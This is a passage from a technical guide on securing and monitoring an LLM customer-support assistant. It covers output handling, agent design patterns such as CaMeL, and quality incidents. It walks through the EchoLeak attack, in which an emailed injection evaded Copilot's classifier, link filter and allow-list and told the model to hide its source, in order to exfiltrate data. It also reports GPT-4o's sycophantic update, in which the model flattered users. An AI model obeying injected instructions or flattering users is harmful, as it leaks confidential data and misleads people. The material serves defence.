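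When an answer quotes a passage, the model should output only the passage's reference number and the application should insert the text, because the model can change a word if it copies the passage itself. The customer still has to work out how the quoted rule applies to their own case, such as a six-week-old order.

For a fixed answer, the code reads the delivery date from the order database and sets the limit with a line such as `limit = 90 if damaged else 30`. The order is 42 days old, which is within the 90-day limit for damaged items, so the code selects a prepared sentence offering a refund. An engineer can test this rule for every number of days, and an update changes the answer for all customers at once. But the code can't handle a kettle that arrived intact and cracked on first use unless someone planned for that case.

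Suppose the retailer gets 20,000 refund questions a day, the model's free-form answers make a false promise 1% of the time, and each false promise costs $40. If the model answered every question, false promises would cost $8,000 a day. If code handled 85% of the questions without error and staff took the other 3,000 at $5 each, the staff would cost $15,000 a day, so replacing the model entirely would lose money. If the model answered those 3,000 instead, false promises would cost $1,200 a day at the same error rate. Unusual questions are probably harder, but even at a 5% error rate the cost would be $6,000 a day, still less than $8,000.

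With these figures, passing a question to staff is worthwhile when the chance of a false promise is above $5/40$, or 12.5%. The chance could easily be higher than that for questions that no document covers. Xing, a critic of OpenAI's proposals, argues in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* that working out when to abstain is worth the expense in critical business systems, where false answers cost far more than the extra computation. The $40 covers only the direct loss. If false promises also drive customers away, as happened to Cursor, the retailer should use a lower threshold.

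## Answers that other software displays, runs or acts on

Model output can do harm through the software that receives it, even if no person reads it, as well as through a customer who believes a false promise. The retailer's assistant sends replies to a web browser, search terms to an order database and refund calls to a payment system. Each program interprets its input by its own rules, so text that looks harmless to a person can load an image from a stranger's server, run a script or move money.

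### One answer, several interpreters

The character "<" in a model's reply can begin an HTML tag, which can make a browser show a picture, create a link or run a script. An application that copies replies straight into a web page therefore gives the model, and anyone who can steer it, some control over the page. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025) advises operators to treat a model's output like input from any other user.

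| Where the text goes | What the program can treat as an instruction | Possible result | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | HTML tags | The browser runs a script or loads a remote image | Encode special characters |
| Database | Quotation marks and SQL keywords | The database reveals or deletes other customers' records | Use parameterized queries |
| Command shell, which runs typed commands | Symbols that separate commands | The server runs a program of the attacker's choice | Run one fixed program and pass the text to it as an argument |
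| File path | Symbols for a parent folder | The application opens a file outside its own folder | Generate filenames in code |
| Terminal, the text window engineers work in | Control sequences | Text vanishes from the screen or a fake prompt appears | Remove control characters |

The terminal is the least obvious entry. Terminals respond to invisible sequences of characters. According to MITRE, which maintains a catalog of software weaknesses, these sequences can move the cursor, clear the screen, imitate a prompt and in some cases run code. In *Terminal DiLLMa*, a 2024 demonstration by Embrace The Red, a command-line tool summarized a malicious web page, and the tool's output cleared the user's screen. If an engineer at the retailer prints old conversations in a terminal, text that a customer sent weeks earlier could cause the same problem.

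Output encoding replaces each special character with a code that the receiving program displays as the original character. In HTML, "<" becomes `&lt;`, which the browser shows as "<" without starting a tag. The right encoding depends on the destination, so the application should apply it at the last step, when the destination is known. If it encodes a reply for HTML before storing it, a customer who later gets the reply in a plain-text email will see `&lt;` instead of "<", and the encoding won't have protected the database.

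Prompts have no equivalent of parameterized queries, but these queries work for model output because the application's own code writes the command and the model supplies only a value. They don't help if the model writes the whole command. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns requests into database queries, and a user who asks it to delete every table. The defense is a database account that can't delete tables.

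### How EchoLeak got past four controls

Encoding everything also removes the bold text, lists and links that make an answer readable. Many applications therefore let the model use Markdown, a simple formatting notation that they convert to HTML, and try to filter out the dangerous parts. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, shows how such filtering can fail.

Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An attacker needed no access to Copilot, and the attack worked in four steps:

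1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search step retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model writes a reply containing the address of an image on the attacker's server, with confidential text added to the address.
4. The employee's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears. The request includes the full address, so the attacker's server receives the confidential text.

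The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click anything. Microsoft had controls that should have interrupted the attack, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how each one failed.

- **The injection classifier** relied on malicious instructions looking different from ordinary mail. Business email is full of requests to people, and the researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient.
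- **The link filter** removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, on the assumption that it could recognize all of them. Markdown has several ways of writing a link or an image. The software that displayed the reply supported more of them than the filter did.
- **The browser allow-list**, known as a content security policy, named the domains from which the page could load images. It assumed that a request to an approved domain would end there. One approved Microsoft service fetched whatever address it was given, so the browser contacted that service and the service contacted the attacker.
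- **Source references** in Copilot's answers could have alerted the employee to the strange email. They depended on the model to include them, and the email contained an instruction to leave it out.

The researchers needed only one gap in each technical control, and they could study the controls one at a time with as many attempts as they liked. Multiplying the controls' failure rates therefore doesn't give such an attacker's chance of getting through. For three controls that each stopped 90% of attacks, that calculation would give one in a thousand, but it assumes that the controls fail independently.

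Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published the flaw on June 11, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The discoverers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would have kept Copilot from reading the attacker's email, but also from answering questions about mail from customers or suppliers.

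A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another leak from the same product, this time after one click on a link to a Microsoft site. Copilot neutralized HTML in its replies only once they were complete, but the browser displayed each reply as it streamed and had already requested the image by then. As before, the allow-list failed because an approved domain would fetch an outside address. That domain was Bing, which was on the allow-list Ravia had published in 2025. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this flaw too.

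### Closing the route out

The retailer can avoid the weakness in Copilot's link filter by listing what it permits instead of what it forbids. The application converts each reply into a tree of elements, such as paragraphs, lists and bold text, and discards every element that isn't on a short list of permitted ones. Writing an image in an unusual way doesn't get it past this filter, because the converter either recognizes the image and drops it or treats the characters as plain text. If the application streams replies, it has to filter each piece before sending it to the browser and hold back any element that is still incomplete.

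Replies still need some links, for example to a product page. The model can output the product number, and the application can insert the URL from its own database. Since the model never writes a URL, it can't attach a customer's data to one. However, the assistant can't link to pages outside that database, such as a manufacturer's repair guide.

A content security policy provides a second barrier. It should list only the server that holds the retailer's own pictures, and that server should return stored files and never fetch an address supplied in a request. Varonis recommends checking every approved domain for such fetching. The policy protects only the retailer's web page. If the assistant also answers by email, the customer's mail program controls what loads, so those replies should be sent as plain text or passed through the same element filter.

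### Valid structure and false content

Tool calls can be restricted much more tightly than replies, because the developer knows in advance which fields the application needs. Serving software can enforce a schema as the model generates output. At each position, it determines which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.

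Restricting a model's output to permitted values forces it to choose one even when none is suitable. Suppose a field called `damaged` accepts only "yes" or "no", and the customer's email says "see photo" with nothing attached. Without the restriction, the model might have a 90% chance of asking for the photo, a 6% chance of writing "yes" and a 4% chance of writing "no". If the software blocks the question, the probabilities become 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", and the application receives what looks like a definite answer. Adding "unclear" as a permitted value fixes this particular problem.

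An attacker can also make a model return a valid but false value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads files one at a time and reports only whether each is an invoice. An injection in a file can still make the model report that file as an invoice, but the attacker gains very little because a fake invoice would have had the same effect.

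Narrow fields help because so little fits into them. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a free answer of 500 tokens can carry up to

$$500 \times \log_2 200{,}000 \approx 8{,}800 \text{ bits}$$

which is room for a page of stolen data or a page of instructions to another model. A field with three permitted values carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

### Limiting what a wrong call can do

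Whatever the cause of a bad tool call, the damage depends on what the tool can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) describes three faults, and the retailer's assistant could have all of them. It would have excessive functionality if it could edit any field of an order when it only needs to read orders and request refunds. It would have excessive permissions if the order lookup used a database account that could read every customer's records. It would have excessive autonomy if the payment system paid out whatever amount the model put in the request.

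The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. OWASP adds that the receiving system should check every request itself and never rely on the model to decide what is allowed. For a refund, the payment code can confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount does not exceed the price paid minus earlier refunds, and that the money goes back to the original card. The $180 refund for a $40 kettle would fail the amount check. The code has to take the customer's identity from the login, because an injection can change any argument the model writes.

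Dave Hayes of the identity software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that restricting a fooled agent to one record turns "a breach into a log entry". Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, objected that restrictions also stop an AI system from finding and repairing its own security gaps, and argued for better feedback instead of more controls. He may be right about agents that maintain software, but a support assistant doesn't make such repairs, and feedback about a wrongly paid refund comes only after the money has been sent.

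Operators can also require a person to approve important actions. The retailer would need an employee to do this, because the customer may be the attacker. Suppose the assistant issues 5,000 refunds a day, five of which result from injections. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take about 83 hours of staff time a day, and employees would see one bad request in every thousand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* (2026) lists approval fatigue as a drawback of mandatory review.

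Staff can manage the reviews if only large refunds need approval. If 1% of 5,000 daily refunds exceed $200, they have 50 to review each day and can spend several minutes on each. An attacker could avoid review by making several $199 claims, so the limit should also apply to a customer's total over a month. The approval screen should show the price, delivery date and past refunds straight from the database, because a summary written by the model may repeat the attacker's false claims.

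### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The checks on refunds work because the payment code can compare each refund with a record. Many actions have no such record; no database contains the correct wording of an email, for example. Some researchers therefore design the agent so that untrusted text can't determine which actions it takes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) supports this approach with much the same argument as David C's post for the NCSC.

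Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still affect | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs | Handle requests that nobody planned for |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email | Change course because of what it finds |
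| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow value | The value for that document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model handles the results without seeing them | The values returned | Let the planning model react to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | The data the program processes | Take steps that the program did not provide for |
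| Context minimization | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion | Respond to details in the message |

They support the patterns with ten worked cases and no measurements. Benchmark results exist for CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 and which combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

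1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
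4. Every value carries tags that track where it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the tags on the arguments.

An injection in the email can't add a tool call, a property that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out in a formal analysis of such agents. It can still change the value in the variable, which is why the tags are necessary. When a program combines two values, the result keeps the labels of both:

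$$L(f(x,y)) = L(x) \cup L(y)$$

Suppose the label U marks untrusted data. An order's price has no label, but a number taken from an email is labeled U, as is any sum of the two. A policy that refuses refund amounts labeled U would stop the $180 because of its origin, but it would also stop a correct $40 from the same email.

This strictness can make an agent worse at its tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested agents on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads. Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved CaMeL's utility, the measure of how well it completed its tasks. Their own agent, Randori, always had its checks on. It performed about as well as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The two agents may not enforce equally strict policies, so the result doesn't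 prove that an agent can run such checks without losing utility.

Papers on other label-based designs also report good results. *APPA* recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with utility between 64.2% and 91%. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for the attacks it used. A common problem with labels is that reading one untrusted email can block an agent's later actions. To address this, *APPA* lets the agent read the email in a separate branch that can return only a value of a prescribed form. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested a planner called FIDES on AgentDojo and reported a "modest loss in utility".

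*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an agent of this kind can't do a job whose steps are written in untrusted data. For example, a customer might email, "Cancel the kettle, order the red one and send it to my office." These instructions are legitimate, but they reach the agent in the same form as an injection.

CaMeL can still leak data. It updates a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a new value. If a program skips an assignment because a bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance without being labeled secret. Garby and colleagues found that the software around the interpreter can also leak data, because it retries a task after a policy blocks it. Whether an attempt was blocked reveals one bit, so an attacker who can cause unlimited retries could obtain a ten-digit phone number in about 34 of them. *On the Relative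 Security of Prompt Injection* shows that refused tool calls can leak data if an outsider can see their arguments. The retailer has good reason to log failed calls, but it should restrict access to the log and keep the arguments out of error messages.

### Redesigning the refund tool

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists a trusted request among CaMeL's assumptions. The retailer can't make that assumption about its customers, so its engineers should write the plan themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar design for a furniture retailer's chatbot, using the action selector and context minimization. Their chatbot searches only internal documents. This retailer's assistant also reads emails, so it needs a quarantined model as well:

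1. A model without tools sorts the request into one of a few types, such as "delivery status", "refund for damage" or "other".
2. For a refund, fixed code takes the customer's identity from the login and fetches that customer's orders.
3. A quarantined model reads the message and the email. It returns one order from the list and the value "yes", "no" or "unclear" for damage.
4. The code applies the return period, calculates the refund from the price paid and sends it to the original card. If the value is "unclear", it asks the customer a prepared question.
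5. A model that sees only the outcome writes the reply.

There is now no field for the $180 in the hidden paragraph. At worst, the email gets an intact kettle recorded as damaged, which pays $40. With five successful injections a day, as in the earlier example, the daily loss falls from $900 to $200. A customer could also get the $40 by lying about the kettle, so the retailer needs a limit on repeat claims anyway.

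The new design makes the assistant less capable. A customer who reports a cracked kettle and asks about a late toaster in the same message gets help with only one of them. The reply can't acknowledge that the kettle was a wedding present. Staff handle requests of the type "other" at $5 each, so 140 of them a day would cancel out the $700 saved.

The whole $700 comes from capping each refund at the price paid, so the retailer can get it more cheaply by enforcing that cap in the payment code and leaving the rest of the assistant unchanged. The full redesign becomes worthwhile if the assistant gains functions whose arguments the code can't check against a record, such as changing a delivery address or writing to suppliers.

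## Quality losses that raise no error

Refund checks limit the money lost to a bad answer, but they don't prevent bad answers. The retailer's assistant could handle cracked kettles well in July and badly in August, with the same documents and no attacker, because someone changed the software that runs the model, a setting or one line of the system prompt. Every request would still return a 200 status.

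### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first was a routing error. Anthropic ran separate servers for short and long contexts. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for the upcoming one-million-token context, which gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31.

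Some users were affected much more than the low average suggests. Routing was "sticky", so someone whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up messages. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to models, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

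The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Three models were affected, one of them for eight days.

The third was a compiler bug in the step that selects the next token. Before drawing a token, the software finds the most probable ones. For speed, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but at certain batch sizes it could drop the most probable one. In the return period example, dropping "30" would leave the assistant saying 60 days 73% of the time and 90 days otherwise.

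An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in 32 bits, so the most probable token could differ between parts of the calculation. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

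The symptoms then changed with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. Engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Its usual checks, including benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups, had not caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model writes a stray character into a program and corrects it after an error message, a benchmark that scores the finished program records a success.

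Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the requests they needed to reproduce the bugs. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't seem to share a cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, because the change seemed routine.

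Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that claim from the postmortem, but the technical detail makes the bugs a credible explanation for the complaints.

### How many requests a comparison needs

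Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. The standard formula for comparing two success rates shows how large an evaluation has to be:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scored requests in each group, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how much error the tester accepts. A 5% significance level means that a comparison raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and 80% power means that it detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. At these levels, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

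For a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.160 + 0.177)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

With only 500 requests per version, the tester would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the same fall.

Anthropic did not publish success rates for the misrouted requests. Suppose they fell from 80% to 40%:

| Comparison | Success rates | Scored requests in each group |
|---|---|---|
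| All traffic, before and after 0.8% goes to the wrong pool | 80% and 79.68% | 250,000 |
| All traffic, before and after 16% goes to the wrong pool | 80% and 73.6% | 680 |
| The right pool and the wrong pool | 80% and 40% | 20 |

When 0.8% of requests are affected, the total moves by only 0.32 percentage points, because the other 99.2% still work. Comparing the pools avoids this dilution. The formula is approximate for groups as small as 20, so a careful tester would score a few more.

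Only the provider can compare pools, because the customer can't see which server answered. The retailer can still group its scores by things it knows, such as cloud platform, prompt version, language and length of conversation. If it checks 20 groups at 5% significance, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Testing each group at 0.25% instead lowers the overall chance to about 5%, and raises the requirement in the last row only from 20 requests to about 37.

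### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes problems that came from the application around the model, the part that an operator like the retailer builds itself. The serving software was working normally.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. After the change, users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company had misjudged whether users preferred better results or shorter waits, and it reversed the change on April 7.

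The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or called a tool. The provider also caches recently processed context to make the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. To reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once. The code instead deleted it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The model kept working, but with less and less record of what it was doing and why. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

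The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

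The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Cache misses are easy to count, so an operator that tracks them might notice a bug like this one without judging any answers.

On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

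Among many evaluations, one score can fall by chance. This one fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely, and deleting a sentence was easy enough that Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

More data would have solved some of these problems, but not a measurement that rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025 and the company then had to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

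The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

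A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident, because people often like being agreed with. The retailer could make the same mistake, since an assistant that approves every refund will get excellent ratings from customers. It therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of refunds that follow the policy. OpenAI has committed to blocking a release over concerns about behavior even when the metrics look good.

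### What caught each problem

| Problem | Days until a fix or rollback began | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 30 | An investigation that user reports prompted |
| Corrupted tokens | 8 | The same investigation |
| Token selection bug | 10 to 18, depending on the model | The same investigation and later reports about Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | 34 | User complaints |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 | User reports |
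| Length instruction | 4 | A broader evaluation, during an investigation that user reports prompted |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 4 | User feedback and internal monitoring after release |

People noticed most of these problems before any test detected them, as in Wu's personal assistant system. Anthropic found only the length instruction through an evaluation, which it ran because users were already complaining. But postmortems, like incident tickets, leave out problems that nobody noticed, so the table probably overstates how dependable user reports are. The retailer's customers are also less likely to notice a decline than programmers who use the same tool all day.

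Similar faults still occurred in September 2026. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relays an explanation from the product lead of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, after complaints about the Astra model. Some skills (reusable instructions) written for earlier models ran too often or kept Astra from checking its work. An optional context-management experiment made the model stop early or reply to old messages, affecting an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 users. OpenAI also removed some misconfigured engines that had measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic.

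### Why identical requests get different answers

When an engineer resends an old request to check for a suspected change, a different answer proves little, because other requests in the same batch can alter the answer even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this happens.

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A model adds long lists of numbers to calculate each logit. The chip divides this work among its cores, and how it divides the work can depend on how many requests are in the batch. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. An identical batch still gives an identical result,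 so the chip isn't behaving randomly.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so wording can change without affecting quality.

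The researchers then rewrote the calculations to use the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the model, and in a separate test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on this work in SGLang, a program for running models. An operator that runs its own model can use such a mode to reproduce bugs. The retailer buys access from a provider, so it has to compare rates or probabilities over many requests.

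### Detecting an unannounced model change

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same, which engineers often call model drift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a cheap test for it. The tester repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the provider returns for the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate, so the test compares their averages over two periods:

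$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens observed and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in each period. To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the tester shuffles the samples between the periods many times and recalculates it. If almost no shuffle gives a value as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

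In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. Used for just over four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, it found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Of those contacted, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned.

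Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by looking for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, and then only one token appears.

To find these prompts, the tester sends short random ones three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. Later checks use five of them, sending each one three times. If the model hasn't changed and each prompt is evenly split between two tokens, a given prompt will still return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts will do so in only about 1 in 1,000 checks, assuming their results are independent.

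Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on average. The method works best at temperature zero, so it is poorly suited to models that no longer have a temperature setting, including those in Anthropic's current API. It also fails if the provider hides the model's first tokens, as some do with reasoning tokens.

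A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by running a genuine copy of the advertised model and measuring how surprising it finds each answer:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Honest providers choose different temperatures and default prompts, which tend to shift all the scores together. The test corrects for this by finding the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on honest configurations.

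With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints no more than 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never raised an alarm.

Earlier tests also compare a provider's output with that of a genuine copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) looks for models that a provider has compressed or fine-tuned. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examined nine providers of Llama models and found that some versions differed more from the original than a different model would have. *API-TAIL* reports that adapted versions of both tests missed 10% substitution once they had to allow for legitimate differences.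 The developers of a competing method ran that comparison, so someone else needs to repeat it.

*API-TAIL* and the test by Zhu and colleagues need the model's weights, so they won't work for Claude or GPT. *Model Equality Testing* needs only two sets of answers, so the retailer could save some now and compare them with later ones to detect a change, but each comparison takes many requests. A dishonest provider could also recognize test requests and answer them with the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) suggests secure hardware that can prove which model is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

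Change detectors would also be a weak defense against a fault like Anthropic's misrouting. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong pool, a check of 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of reaching that pool. An alarm also means only that the output has changed, not necessarily for the worse, so the retailer should respond to one by running its evaluation set, a fixed collection of test requests with a way to score the answers.

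### How to release a change

The retailer should pin the model, which means requesting a specific version instead of a name that the provider can point at a newer one. With each answer, it should store the versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions and search index, along with settings such as reasoning effort. The retailer still needs to test regularly, because pinning doesn't stop the provider from changing its servers, as Sonnet 4's users discovered.

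Every prompt change needs an evaluation, even the addition of one sentence about length. The retailer can use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones, because only the questions on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose a new prompt turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Detecting that three-point fall in accuracy takes about 600 shared questions, compared with 2,900 per version when each version gets different questions.

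The set should include conversations that resume after an hour, long conversations and requests in other languages, since a bug may affect only one of these. Someone should read a sample of the answers, and if they feel uneasy without being able to say why, that is a good reason to delay the release while others look into it. If several changes go out together, the retailer should test the combination as well as each change, because OpenAI's changes had looked good separately.

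The retailer should then release the new version to a small share of customers. If a prompt lowers the success rate by three points, releasing it to everyone adds 30,000 bad answers a day, while releasing it to 1% adds 300. The retailer would still get 10,000 requests a day from that 1%, so it could collect the 2,900 it needs in about seven hours if software can score them. It should keep each conversation on one version, since switching halfway through would mix the results.

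Each stage should last several days, even if the numbers look good sooner. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the problem with GPT-4o took a weekend to become clear. The retailer should compare the versions within each group of customers as well as overall, just as Anthropic needed to compare its pools.

Before the release, the retailer should also decide which results will trigger a rollback. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for its full rollback, so it first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The retailer can restore an old prompt much faster, but it should also restore the model version it tested with that prompt. A rollback doesn't recover refunds or remove bad notes the assistant has saved. The retailer also can't return to a model its provider has retired, so it should finish moving customers to the replacement while the old model is still available.

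## Gateways: routing, retries and limits on cost

To release a new prompt to 1% of customers, the retailer has to split requests between the old version and the new one. The gateway is a convenient place to do this because every model call passes through it. This also makes it a good place to limit spending and recover from a provider's errors, and an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal prompts or keys.

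### What a gateway does to a request

When the assistant sends the model a question about the cracked kettle, a typical gateway takes these steps:

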